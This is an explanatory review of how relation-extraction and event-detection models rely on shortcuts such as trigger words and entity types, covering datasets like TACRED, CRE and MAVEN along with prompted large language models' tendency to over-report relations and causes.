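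The choice of pairs makes this worse. Most pairs of entities in ordinary text are unrelated, so to avoid wasted labelling, the collection method favoured pairs that were likely to be related. If a sentence reports a birth, the labelled pair is usually the person who was born and the date. The "no relation" labels therefore fall mostly on sentences that don't state any relation of interest. Rosenman and colleagues infer this from the collection method and don't count the negatives of each kind. If they are right, TACRED's training data contains many negatives without "born" and very few in which "born" is about someone else.

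TACRED's own test set has the same gap, so testing on it hides the problem. *TACRED Revisited* looked at test sentences with an extra entity of the same type as a marked one, and found that four models made about as many errors on them as on the rest. But an extra person can mislead a model only if the sentence states the relation about that person, and perhaps few of these sentences do.

In the same study, linguists sorted 1,017 errors by cause. In 646 of them, the models had missed a relation. Among the other 371, the largest group was 109 errors in which the models accepted a relation that the sentence states about another entity. In one case, the police had detained "Bruno's wife", Dayana Rodrigues, who was found with the baby of someone called Samudio. The models labeled Rodrigues and Samudio as married.

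### Three rules that ignore part of the question

Rosenman and colleagues define three heuristics, rules that each ignore part of the input:

- The event heuristic, which would make Loomis and Norman Mailer spouses, accepts any pair if the sentence expresses the relation at all.
- The type heuristic uses only the types of the two entities and the relation. For a date of birth, it accepts any person with any date.
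- The event+type heuristic accepts a pair if both of the other rules do.

The table applies them to the date-of-birth relation.

| Sentence | Marked pair | Correct answer | Event | Type | Event+type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed was born in 1561, the son of John | Ed, 1561 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ed was born in 1561, the son of John | John, 1561 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ed was born in 1561, the son of John | Ed, John | no | yes | no | no |
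| Ed met John in 1561 | John, 1561 | no | no | yes | no |

The combined rule is wrong only about John and 1561, which is the kind of negative that TACRED mostly lacks.

The type heuristic is most useful when only one relation fits a pair of types. In TACRED, the only relation between a person and a religion is the person's religion. Rosenman and colleagues ran a model built on RoBERTa over 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that name a person and a religion. The model labeled 8,156 of them as stating that the person had that religion. Of the 100 labels they checked, 42 were wrong, which suggests about 3,400 errors in total. The model wasn't using types alone, since it would then have accepted all 21,284 sentences.

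### Building a test from a model's suspicious answers

To measure how much models rely on the combined rule, Rosenman and colleagues built a challenge set called CRE, short for Challenging RE. They used real sentences, found in three steps:

1. They ran a TACRED-trained SpanBERT model, the "seed model", over more than 10 million sentences from Wikipedia.
2. They kept sentences in which at least two pairs of entities had suitable types for a relation and the model assigned that relation to both.
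3. They drew 100 of these sentences at random for each of 30 relations, and two of them labelled every suitable pair by hand as yes or no.

The second step works because two identical answers about one sentence often can't both be right. If a model gives both Ed and John the birth year 1561, at least one answer is probably wrong. But for some relations, such as sibling, both answers can easily be right, since a person may have several siblings.

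The result has 10,844 items (4,819 positive and 6,025 negative) in 3,000 sentences. In 57% of the sentences, the correct answer is yes for one entity pair and no for another, so a program that ignores which entities are marked can't get all of those items right.

### What the models accepted

Rosenman and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on TACRED and three question-answering models that were not. One classifier used KnowBERT, a version of BERT with added information from Wikipedia and WordNet. The last column of the table shows the share of positives a model accepted minus the share of negatives it accepted, in percentage points. A model that accepts everything or answers at random scores 0.

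| Model | Correct on positives | Correct on negatives | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT classifier (seed model) | 89.7% | 42.5% | 32.2 |
| BERT classifier | 70.0% | 64.8% | 34.8 |
| KnowBERT classifier | 84.2% | 62.9% | 47.1 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 82.9% | 65.3% | 48.2 |
| SpanBERT question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% | 50.2 |
| BERT question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% | 33.8 |
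| ALBERT question answering | 71.5% | 78.8% | 50.3 |

The classifiers wrongly accepted between 35% and 58% of the negatives. A model that strictly followed the combined rule would accept nearly every negative whose sentence states the relation, so the classifiers seem to take some account of which entities are marked, but not reliably.

The seed model's 42.5% is the least informative number in the table. Every sentence was selected because this model made at least two positive predictions for it. That makes at least 6,000 positive predictions, but only 4,819 examples are positive, so at least 1,181 of the predictions had to be wrong. The selection alone therefore capped the seed model's score on the negatives at about 80%, and it also raised the model's score on the positives.

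The other three classifiers played no part in selecting the sentences, so their 63% to 65% is better evidence of a general problem. But even these figures don't measure how often the models would make the error in ordinary text. Models trained on the same data probably share weaknesses, so sentences that SpanBERT got wrong are likely to be harder than average for the others too.

Some negatives in CRE, unlike John and 1561, come from sentences that don't state the relation about anyone else. One such sentence says that a university has 400 beds in an apartment complex, and the model misread 400 as an organisation's number of members. For this relation, CRE has only 41 positives in 100 sentences, so at least 59 of the sentences don't state it about any labelled pair. The 57% of sentences with both a yes and a no would give a purer measure, but Rosenman and colleagues don't report separate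 scores for them.

Precision falls sharply when the CRE negatives are added to the TACRED test set, and the CRE paper interprets this as a sign that the classifiers follow the combined rule. Some of the fall, however, would occur even if a classifier rejected most of the new negatives. On the TACRED test, the SpanBERT classifier finds about 2,360 of the 3,325 positives and makes about 970 false claims. If it rejected 90% of the 6,025 new negatives, the remaining 600 would still lower its precision from 71% to 60%. The question-answering version of SpanBERT did much better on the negatives, but its precision was 36.0%, below the classifier's 43.3%, because it had done worse on TACRED to begin with.

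Accuracy on the negatives avoids this problem, but a model can improve it just by rejecting the relation more often, so it means little without accuracy on the positives.

### Asking a question instead of choosing a label

The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the text. To use them for relation extraction, Rosenman and colleagues turned each item into two questions, one about each entity. For Mark and Facebook, one question was "Who founded FB?" and the other was about what Mark founded. If the model answered either question with the other entity, they counted it as saying yes to the relation.

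They concluded that question-answering models are more sensitive to who takes part in an event. The evidence for this is mixed. The question-answering version of SpanBERT scored much higher than the SpanBERT classifier, but that classifier was the seed model, and selecting the examples had lowered its score. ALBERT has no matching classifier in the comparison. Only BERT allows a fair comparison, and there the question-answering model was less likely to accept a relation, scoring 6 points higher on the negatives and 7 points lower on the positives.

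The two kinds of model also differed in their training data and their task. Cohen, Rosenman and Goldberg (2020), in *Supervised Relation Classification as Two-way Span-Prediction*, separated these by converting TACRED itself into questions and training models on those. This should help because a classifier that learns from Ed and 1561 only has to output "date of birth", while a model asked who was born in 1561 has to pick out "Ed" from all the words in the sentence, including "John". The model can then learn from positive examples some of what it would have learned from TACRED's missing negatives.

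Cohen and colleagues also varied the wording, using full questions in one version, only the name of the relation in another, and an arbitrary symbol for each relation in a third. The table shows their results on CRE with BERT.

| Training | Correct on positives | Correct on negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, TACRED | 70.0% | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| Question answering, SQuAD 2.0 | 62.9% | 70.9% | 67.4% |
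| TACRED with arbitrary symbols | 55.0% | 75.5% | 66.4% |
| TACRED with relation names | 66.6% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| TACRED with full questions | 72.5% | 75.0% | 73.9% |

With full questions, accuracy on the negatives rose by 10 points with no loss on the positives, even though the TACRED labels were the same, so gaps in those labels are not the whole explanation. Requiring the model to point at the answer wasn't enough by itself, since the version with arbitrary symbols did no better overall than the classifier. The wording of the questions seems to have made the difference, perhaps because a word like "born" directs the model to the relevant part of the sentence.

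The classifier may have used a smaller version of BERT than the others, which would make comparing it with them unfair. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the three wordings. With the stronger ALBERT, full questions reached 81.2% on the positives and 79.5% on the negatives. The method is slower because the model has to answer two questions for every relation that fits the entity types.

### Adding the missing negatives to the training data

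If the classifiers make the error because they rarely saw such negatives, training on some should reduce it. Rosenman and colleagues added about half of CRE (5,504 items, equal in size to 8% of TACRED's training set) to the training data and tested on the other half.

| Classifier | Positives, before → after | Negatives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 89.5% → 85.7% | 41.6% → 83.4% |
| BERT | 68.4% → 86.1% | 63.7% → 72.7% |
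| KnowBERT | 83.0% → 81.9% | 62.5% → 82.7% |
| RoBERTa | 85.4% → 83.4% | 68.0% → 82.6% |

Accuracy on the negatives rose by 9 to 42 points. F1 on the ordinary TACRED test barely changed, except for BERT's, which rose from 67.5 to 69.9. The classifiers could evidently do much better on CRE, and their TACRED scores hardly reflected the improvement.

It is less certain that the retrained classifiers learned to check who was born. Both halves of CRE come from the same seed model, encyclopedia and two annotators, so a classifier could also have learned patterns specific to this dataset. For example, 76% of the items about a person's children are negative, but only 31% of those about a person's religion. A program that always gave the more common answer for each relation would be right on 60% of the positives and 64% of the negatives. The retrained classifiers did far better, so base rates can't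 explain the whole result. The classifiers may also have learned to accept the person nearest to the word "born", which would often give the right answer without checking who the sentence says was born.

*FREDA* (Strobl, Trabelsi and Zaïane, 2022) provides a more independent test because it used its own annotators and method of selecting sentences. Every ordered pair of entities in a sentence counts as an example. A sentence that calls Princess Alberta a daughter of Queen Victoria and Prince Albert therefore gives two positives for the child relation and four negatives, including Victoria as a child of Albert. In total, 10,022 sentences produced 11,160 positives and 232,678 negatives.

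Strobl and colleagues trained BERT models on this data and tested them on seven relations in CRE, next to a TACRED-trained KnowBERT.

| Relation in CRE | FREDA-trained: precision / recall | TACRED-trained: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.99 |
| Spouse | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.86 |
| Sibling | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.89 |
| Founder | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
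| All seven | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

These scores, combined with the number of positives and negatives in CRE, imply that the TACRED-trained model accepted about 46% of the date-of-birth negatives and the FREDA-trained one about 4%. For spouses, the shares are roughly 37% and 9%. The FREDA-trained models had not seen any of CRE, so they can't have learned its quirks. But they had an advantage, because FREDA's sentences come from Wikipedia, like CRE's, whereas TACRED's come from news and web text. They also missed more of the true relations than the TACRED-trained models did, especially founders.

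Very little data of this kind may be enough. One annotator labelled 100 sentences about spouses in roughly 15 minutes, and a model trained on them reached an F1 of 0.69 on CRE's spouse items, compared with 0.68 for KnowBERT trained on TACRED. But a second annotator's 100 sentences gave only 0.56, hardly better than the 0.52 a program would get by accepting every pair.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

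There don't seem to be any published CRE scores for recent large language models. Newer work on shortcuts in relation extraction mostly covers other problems. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) swaps the names in test sentences to catch models that guess a relation from the names. Arzt and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another. A version of LLaMA 3.1 scored 0.87 on the *New York Times* data it was trained for and 0.45 on TACRED. But to make the datasets comparable, they kept only *New York Times* items with a single pair of entities, so those items can't show whether a model mixes up two pairs.

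Language model researchers call the missing skill entity binding, which means keeping track of what goes with whom. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies it with sentences like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". *Slot Machines* (2026) uses a harder construction, "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which one word has to be linked to two people in different ways. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly gave wrong answers about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect on a control version in which "Bob consumes food" was a separate sentence, so they could handle the words and had trouble only with the links. The sentence about Ed has a more ordinary structure, so a model that fails on Alice and Bob may well get it right.

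A similar error occurs when models act on instructions. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that models from every family tested sometimes chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong thing, for instance by emailing the wrong Alex. None chose the wrong tool. Some of the other requests were ambiguous, though, such as one to delete an old launch-plan document when there were several.

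The closest recent equivalent to CRE may be a dataset of relations between concepts in academic abstracts, such as a method and the task it is used for. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) describes 15,575 pairs, of which 14,048 are unrelated. With prompting, GPT-5 mini averaged 20.6% precision and 63.8% recall. Low precision is expected when there are nine unrelated pairs for every related one, but the model's accuracy of 56.7% implies that it predicted a relation for at least 37% of the unrelated pairs. T5, a much older model trained on pairs from the same dataset, did so for at most about 4%. Abstracts state many relations, so many of GPT-5 mini's false positives probably involved concepts that the text relates to something else, though the study doesn't count these separately.

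## Do event detectors read the context or memorise the trigger?

Event detection means finding the words in a text that refer to events and labelling each with an event type, such as Attack or Death. The same word can refer to different events. *Behind the Scenes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "left", which refers to a movement when a flight left Washington and to a death when Steve Jobs "left this world". Similarly, "went" refers to a movement when a president went to London and to a death in "Grandpa went to heaven". In "the left bank of the river", "left" refers to no event.

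In event detection, the system has to label the trigger itself, whereas "born" in the sentence about Ed and John was a clue to a relation between two other things. In *GLEN*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2023) phrase the last step as a yes/no question that includes the trigger word: does this trigger indicate an event of this type? A system can hardly answer that without using the word, so some reliance on the trigger is correct. The strict rule behind competency problems, that no single word should predict the label, would make little sense for a trigger like "assassinated".

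An event detector has to decide whether a word refers to an event and, if so, which type. For many words, the word alone shows the type but not whether there is an event. A detector that memorises the trigger makes the mistake of giving a word the same answer whatever the rest of the sentence says.

### MAVEN's official negatives

*MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was the largest human-labelled event detection dataset when it was published. It has 4,480 Wikipedia documents and 118,732 event mentions of 168 types. The types are simplified from FrameNet, a database in which linguists have grouped words by the kind of situation they describe.

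The negatives came out of the labelling process:

1. A program picked out every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, plus any phrase that matched a FrameNet entry. These were the candidates.
2. For each candidate, the program suggested 15 event types, and for some it filled in a default answer.
3. Two crowd workers labelled each document, and a more experienced annotator then made the final decisions.
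4. Candidates that the annotators didn't mark as events became the official negatives.

There are 497,261 of these negatives, or about four for every event. To check that the first step wasn't missing events, an expert labelled every word in 50 documents from scratch. All the triggers the expert found were on the candidate list.

Earlier datasets listed only the events, and each team chose its own negatives. That made scores hard to compare, because the same system gets a lower F1 on a test with more negatives, as with the "married" rule. With a fixed list, every system has the same opportunities to make a false positive.

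A fixed list of candidates can still be easy to classify. In *Event Detection Explorer*, Zhang, Ingale and colleagues (2022) counted 50,388 different candidate words in the part of MAVEN with public labels. Only 7,074 of them ever trigger an event. A program could reject the other 86% by looking them up in a list, without reading any sentences. The informative negatives are those whose word triggers an event elsewhere.

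Negative examples seem to be numerous enough to cause trouble for event detectors. Of the mistakes a BERT-based model made on MAVEN's development set, 48.5% were negatives classified as events, and 27.2% were events classified as negatives. Only about 24% were confusions between event types.

### What an audit of MAVEN found

Zhang and colleagues found that, of the 7,074 words that trigger an event at least once, 4,648 (66%) only ever trigger one type. This is partly because most of the words are rare, so the figure is limited evidence that a detector could rely on memorising triggers. A word that triggers only one event in the dataset can't have two types. Only 963 words trigger 20 or more events, and these account for 78% of all the events. Even among these 963 words, 585 (61%) have one type that is far more common than the others.

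Three of the common words show how differently the two decisions can behave.

| Word | Most common event type | Other event types | Negative | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 174 (Catastrophe) | 8 | 153 | 54% |
| damage | 619 (Damaging) | 3 | 275 | 69% |
| storm | 925 (Catastrophe) | 22 | 771 | 55% |

When "crash" reports an event, a program that always answers Catastrophe is right 96% of the time. But the word alone is almost no help in deciding whether it reports an event at all. A model can therefore choose the event type by memorising the trigger, and for words like this, the negative examples are what make it necessary to use the rest of the sentence.

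### Negatives that teach a model to reject a word

Negative examples can also make a model reject a trigger word too often. If most of the word's occurrences in the training data are negative, the easiest rule to learn is to always reject it.

In their audit, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT-based detector on MAVEN and tested it on "The storm hits New York" and "The storm damages a lot of houses". The detector didn't mark "storm" as an event in either sentence. They suggest that the 771 negative examples may be the cause.

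That explanation is a guess, and the counts don't fit it very well. "Storm" is an event 947 times and a negative 771 times, so a model that went by the word alone should mark it as an event. Something else in the two sentences must have led the model to reject it. Perhaps short sentences in the present tense were too unlike Wikipedia, or the model had learned to mark the verb and not the noun. Retraining the detector without the 771 negatives would have tested the first explanation, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this.

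Adding harder negatives could replace one keyword rule with its opposite. Suppose a dataset builder added 2,000 sentences in which "storm" reports no event, and the share of "storm" sentences that do report one fell from 55% to 25%. A model that rejected every "storm" would then be right three times out of four, and it would score just as well on a test set built the same way.

Some of the 771 negatives may also be mislabelled. One is "storm" in a sentence about a hurricane that formed in the Caribbean "as the seventeenth tropical storm". Zhang and colleagues think it should count as an event, but one could equally say that the event is the forming and that "storm" only names the thing that formed. Either convention would work if the annotators applied it consistently. But if they label similar storms differently, the context no longer predicts the label. A model can then do little better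 than learn how often each label occurs with the word, which is the habit the negatives are supposed to prevent.

MAVEN probably has a fair amount of this inconsistency. When different experienced annotators relabelled 1,000 documents, their agreement on triggers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked around 10,000 labels by hand and considered 2,579 of them, about a quarter, debatable. The share in the whole dataset is probably lower, because they took up to ten examples of every event type that a frequent word triggers. Such a sample would include the only "storm" labelled Bodily Harm but just ten of the 925 labelled Catastrophe, and unusual labels for a word are often mistakes.

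The audit's detector found no Building event in the test sentence "We will build a house" or in three similar ones. Zhang and colleagues blame the dataset's narrow range of topics, but whether the detector was wrong also depends on convention. All four sentences describe plans, which are not events under a rule that counts only things that have happened.

### Choosing the type without reading the sentence

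In few-shot event classification, the trigger is already marked, so systems don't have to decide whether a word is a trigger. The task is otherwise like the original FewRel test, but with event types instead of relations. By 2021, systems had reached around 90% accuracy on such tests.

Wang, Xu and colleagues suspected that the triggers explained much of this. An event type in MAVEN has 66 triggers on average, but the five most common account for 63% of its examples. So if a test draws examples at random, the same few words keep coming up. In more than half of the tests they generated from MAVEN, the new sentence had the same trigger as one of the examples.

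They wrote two programs that use only the trigger. String Match chooses the type whose examples include the same trigger, and guesses if none do. GloVe Match compares triggers using GloVe, a published list of word vectors with one vector per word, whatever the sentence. "Left" therefore has the same vector in the sentence about the flight and the one about Steve Jobs.

They also sampled the tests in two new ways. One picks every trigger of a type equally often, however rare it is. The other picks confusing triggers, which are unlike the other triggers of their own type but similar to those of the competing types. The table shows accuracy on MAVEN with five types and five examples of each, where random guessing would score 20%.

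| System | What it sees | Ordinary test | All triggers equally likely | Confusing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String Match | Trigger | 61.1% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| GloVe Match | Trigger | 85.0% | 59.7% | 45.7% |
| BiLSTM | Whole sentence | 85.6% | 61.0% | 49.0% |
| BERT | Whole sentence | 90.5% | 69.3% | 60.5% |

The BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, read the whole sentence but scored less than a point higher on the ordinary test than a program that read only one word. That test evidently couldn't show whether a system used the context.

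The drops in the other columns are harder to interpret. Wang, Xu and colleagues take them as evidence that models over-rely on triggers, but rare words would be harder for any system that has seen few examples of them. The confusing triggers were also chosen by their GloVe vectors, which particularly disadvantages GloVe Match and the BiLSTM because both use those vectors. BERT doesn't use them, and its lead over GloVe Match grew from 6 points on the ordinary test to 15 on the confusing one. So BERT got some information from the sentence, and this mattered most when the trigger was misleading.

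Their two remedies helped only a little. One adds noise to the trigger's vector during training, in the direction that most worsens the model's performance, to make the vector less reliable. The other hides the trigger and trains the model to reconstruct it from the rest of the sentence. Together they raised BERT's accuracy on the new MAVEN tests by at most 2 points, after it had fallen by 17 to 37 points.

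In *MsPrompt*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same concentration in another dataset, FewEvent. Three words trigger 65% of its marriage events, and 99.5% of the events triggered by "work" belong to three types. Their system gives a language model a short definition of each term and has it fill in two blanks, first the trigger and then the event type. With four examples per type, its F1 on FewEvent was 60.7, compared with 57.6 for the best earlier system. With eight, it scored lower than that system, at 60.8 against 65.7. On confusing triggers, it led the same system by about 10 points. Although the system is meant to reduce dependence on triggers, removing the step that finds them lowered its F1 on a different dataset from 69.9 to 64.3.

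In both studies, every test sentence contains an event of one of the types the model can choose from. Neither study therefore tests whether a model can recognise that a word does not refer to an event, such as "left" in "the left bank of the river".

### The trigger curse

*Honey or Poison?* (2021) describes a dilemma it calls the trigger curse. A model generalises badly if it relies too much on the trigger, and detects events badly if it relies on it too little. The paper's remedy uses causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from correlations.

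In the paper's causal graph, the trigger is a confounder, a common cause of the context and the model's answer. It influences the context because a writer who has chosen "founded" then needs a founder and something to found. It influences the answer directly because the word is part of the model's input. When a model is trained on a few sentences in which the trigger always accompanies the context, training can't separate how much each contributes to the model's success.

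The standard correction is called backdoor adjustment. Ordinary training estimates the answer Y for a context c with whatever triggers t occur in that context:

P(Y | c) = Σₜ P(Y | c, t) × P(t | c)

If the only example of founding an organisation uses "founded", then P(t | c) is 1 for "founded" and 0 for everything else. Backdoor adjustment asks what the answer would be if someone set the context independently of the trigger, which causal inference writes as do(c):

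P(Y | do(c)) = Σₜ P(Y | c, t) × P(t | e)

Here P(t | e) is the probability of trigger t for event e, whether or not t appears in the example. To estimate it, the method hides the example's trigger and has a language model suggest other words for the gap. The original trigger keeps a fixed share of the weight, and the rest is divided among the suggestions according to the probabilities the language model assigns them. The system then trains on the weighted mixture.

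To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the example is "They founded a company", and a system scores how well each version of it matches two new sentences.

| Trigger in the example | Weight | "She established a bakery" | "His fears were well founded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| founded | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| established | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| started | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.54 | 0.51 |

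With the original example alone, the system scores the sentence about fears higher, at 0.8 to 0.3. After the adjustment, the sentence about the bakery scores slightly higher. The paper reports significant improvements on MAVEN and two news datasets, ACE05 and KBP17.

The two columns also show that the method mostly helps with sentences that express the event in other words. But "His fears were well founded" still scores 0.51, because the mixture contains no sentences that use "founded" in a non-event sense. To learn that the word doesn't always signal an event, a model needs negative examples that contain it.

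### Prompted language models

These systems were all small and had to learn what an event is from labelled examples. Large language models can attempt the task from a description, and early results showed almost the opposite fault. In *Keyword-Centric Prompting for One-Shot Event Detection with Self-Generated Rationale Enhancements*, Li and Deng (2025) found that prompted models treated far too many words as triggers. With four examples per event type, LLaMA2-13B, a model from 2023, had 65.3% recall and 5.2% precision on ACE05. When asked about executions, a model given an ordinary prompt picked out "killings" in a sentence about police arresting suspects.

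Li and Deng first gave the models a list of typical triggers for each event type and pointed out any that occurred in the sentence. False positives from GPT-3.5 fell by more than half overall but increased on the listed words. For example, "form" was listed as a trigger for starting an organisation, and the model wrongly accepted "forming an antiwar bloc". In their second method, the model proposes further candidate triggers, then writes an argument for or against each one before answering. With this method, it correctly rejected "forming" because no company or other organisation had come into existence. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model they tested, scored an F1 of 34.0 with ordinary prompting, 49.6 with the list and 57.6 with the arguments.

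Some associations persisted despite this. When asked about marriages, the model wrote that a sentence described a marriage breaking down, but still gave "divorce" as the trigger.

The negative examples in the prompt also mattered. Li and Deng favoured negatives containing words the model had proposed as triggers, to show it why a plausible word was wrong. With randomly chosen negatives, LLaMA2-13B's F1 fell from 45.1 to 38.3. But with more than five negatives per prompt, the model began to miss real events, so prompts as well as training data can teach a model to reject too much.

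*Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of Bangla news, misspelled either the trigger or its context to test the effect of each separately. The larger language models clearly beat older BERT-style models at finding the trigger and naming the event when the trigger was misspelled, but the gap was much smaller when only the context was. The larger models may have worked out the misspelled trigger from the sentence around it, which would suggest they read the context, or they may just be better at recognising misspelled words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

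The most direct recent test is in *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 330 items has a sentence from Chinese-language data and three to six candidate triggers, and the model must select those that refer to something that really happened. The wrong options come from mistakes that language models had made when labelling the news articles. They include plans, hypotheticals, metaphors, names and events that the sentence says didn't happen. Verbs of denial count as events, so in "The minister denied meeting the ambassador" the right answer would be "denied" but not "meeting".

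| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.817 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.654 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.610 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.589 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The low scores are hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues don't report what share of the candidates is correct. If half were correct, selecting every candidate would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than the last three models in the table score. The top scores are more impressive, but some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about conventions, such as whether a planned event counts. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have had an advantage because it proposed the original triggers, although people later reviewed every item.

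The test also doesn't pair its sentences. A model that selects "built" in one item and rejects "build" in another may be using the context, which shows that the second is only a plan, or it may have learned that past-tense verbs are usually right. To tell these apart, a test would need to use the same past-tense verbs in sentences where the event happened and in sentences where it didn't, such as "If they had built the bridge".

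## Do large language models still respond to the trigger instead of the relation?

A language model prompted with a description of a relation can attempt to extract it without any training on the benchmark. Such a model can't have learned from the benchmark's labels that sentences with "because" are usually positive and sentences with "after" usually aren't, but it may have learned something similar from the ordinary text in its training data.

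Researchers have known since 2022 that large language models answer yes too often. A model can do this even when the text contains no trigger, so the tendency alone doesn't prove that models respond to triggers.

### A reluctance to answer "no relation"

Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, 2022) gave GPT-3 up to five labelled examples per prompt and asked how pairs of drugs, proteins, genes or diseases were related. Averaged over three datasets, recall was 70.0% and precision was 25.6%. They attributed part of the low precision to pairs with none of the target relations.

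Small models trained on the same 100 examples did better but had the same weakness. The best, RoBERTa-large, averaged 75.4% recall and 37.2% precision. The choice of examples is probably part of the reason. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues spread them evenly over the labels, so only about a fifth or a sixth of the drug and protein examples were labelled "no relation", although most of the test pairs were unrelated.

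In *GPT-RE*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, and greatly reduced it by choosing the prompt's examples differently. On TACRED, the model's F1 rose from 33.5 with examples from sentences similar to the test sentence to 72.1 with examples chosen by a small model trained on the whole dataset. On ACE05, where 95.6% of the pairs are unrelated, the same change raised F1 from 6.3 to 68.7. But the small model alone scored 69.7 on TACRED and 70.1 on ACE05, so it may account for most of the improvement. It would tend to match an unrelated pair with other unrelated pairs, and the language model could then do well by copying the most common label in the prompt.

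The format of the question matters too. Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023), in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 1,000 items from TACRED. Its recall was 74.8% and its precision 32.1%, which implies that it named a relation for more than a third of the unrelated pairs. They then turned the task into multiple choice, writing out each relation as a sentence about the two entities. This raised every model's average F1 over four datasets, but it made FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, over-report relations on TACRED. The model's recall rose from 47.9% to 82.9%, while its precision fell from 52.1% to 40.6%.

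### Over-reporting causes

The tendency to respond to the trigger is particularly strong with causation. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023), Gao, Ding and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a sentence and asked whether two of its events were causally related. They ran the tests in March and April 2023. The table compares the newest of the four, the original GPT-4, with a small RoBERTa model trained on each dataset.

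| Dataset | GPT-4: causal pairs right | GPT-4: non-causal pairs right | GPT-4: precision | RoBERTa: causal pairs right | RoBERTa: non-causal pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 94.7% | 41.4% | 27.2% | 63.8% | 82.8% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 97.4% | 39.1% | 6.1% | 62.3% | 86.4% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 92.4% | 33.9% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 87.1% |

GPT-4 wrongly accepted 59% to 66% of the non-causal pairs. Its precision varies far more, mostly because only about 4% of the Causal-TimeBank pairs are causal, compared with 17% to 19% in the other two datasets.

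Some of these errors may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the dataset's labeling rule. Hagen and colleagues note that Causal-TimeBank marks only causal links that the text makes explicit. The task in the prompt was just to decide whether a causal relationship existed, so a model that correctly inferred an unstated cause would be marked wrong.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training text is unbalanced because writers often state that one event led to another, with words like "lead to" and "therefore", but hardly ever mention that two events are unrelated.

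This explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it directly, and it can't be the whole one. Text-davinci-003 was presumably trained on similar text, yet it correctly rejected 54% to 72% of the non-causal pairs, far more than GPT-4 did.

They also suspect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. When they applied it to a small open model, accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. But text-davinci-003, which they describe as text-davinci-002 with RLHF added, rejected many more non-causal pairs than its predecessor on all three datasets (67.7% against 43.1% on EventStoryLine).

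*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu, repeats the lopsided-text explanation as one possibility. It also describes the opposite error in Qwen models, which often answer that there isn't enough information to infer a causal relation when the passage provides plenty. Zhao and colleagues call this causal neglect and suspect that later training made the models more cautious. If writers rarely mention the absence of a cause, that should affect every company's training data, so something else must explain why GPT and Qwen models err in opposite directions.

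Zhao and colleagues also warn that many studies have tested only GPT models or a few others. The 2023 figures come from four OpenAI models of that time and may not hold for language models in general.

### Answering yes without a trigger

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues shows why over-reporting isn't evidence of trigger reliance. It used COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. In one question, a man fell unconscious, and the two possible causes are that an assailant struck him in the head or that the assailant took his wallet. Given both options, GPT-4 chose the right one in 98.1% of the questions. When Gao and colleagues asked about each option separately, it accepted 97.9% of the right ones, but also 61.5% of the wrong ones.

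That example gives the events in separate short sentences with no "because" or "therefore" between them, so it contains no trigger. GPT-4 could evidently identify the better explanation, but its threshold for answering yes was too low.

How readily text-davinci-003 called a pair causal also depended on the prompt. With the standard question, it correctly rejected 68% of EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs. It rejected 47% when the question used the phrase "lead to" and 92% when the question asked about "one-step" causation, but with the "one-step" question it also missed more than half of the causal pairs. Adding six examples to the prompt lowered the share of non-causal pairs it rejected to 18%, even though four of the six were non-causal.

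More recent models can do much better on a related task. In *HeRE*, Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026) took passages from Hebrew Wikipedia that mention two entities and asked whether each passage states a relation that Wikidata lists for the pair. The negatives are passages that don't state the relation, and a model that answered from memory would tend to accept them. On 500 passages, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.921, Gemini 3 Flash 0.917 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.890.

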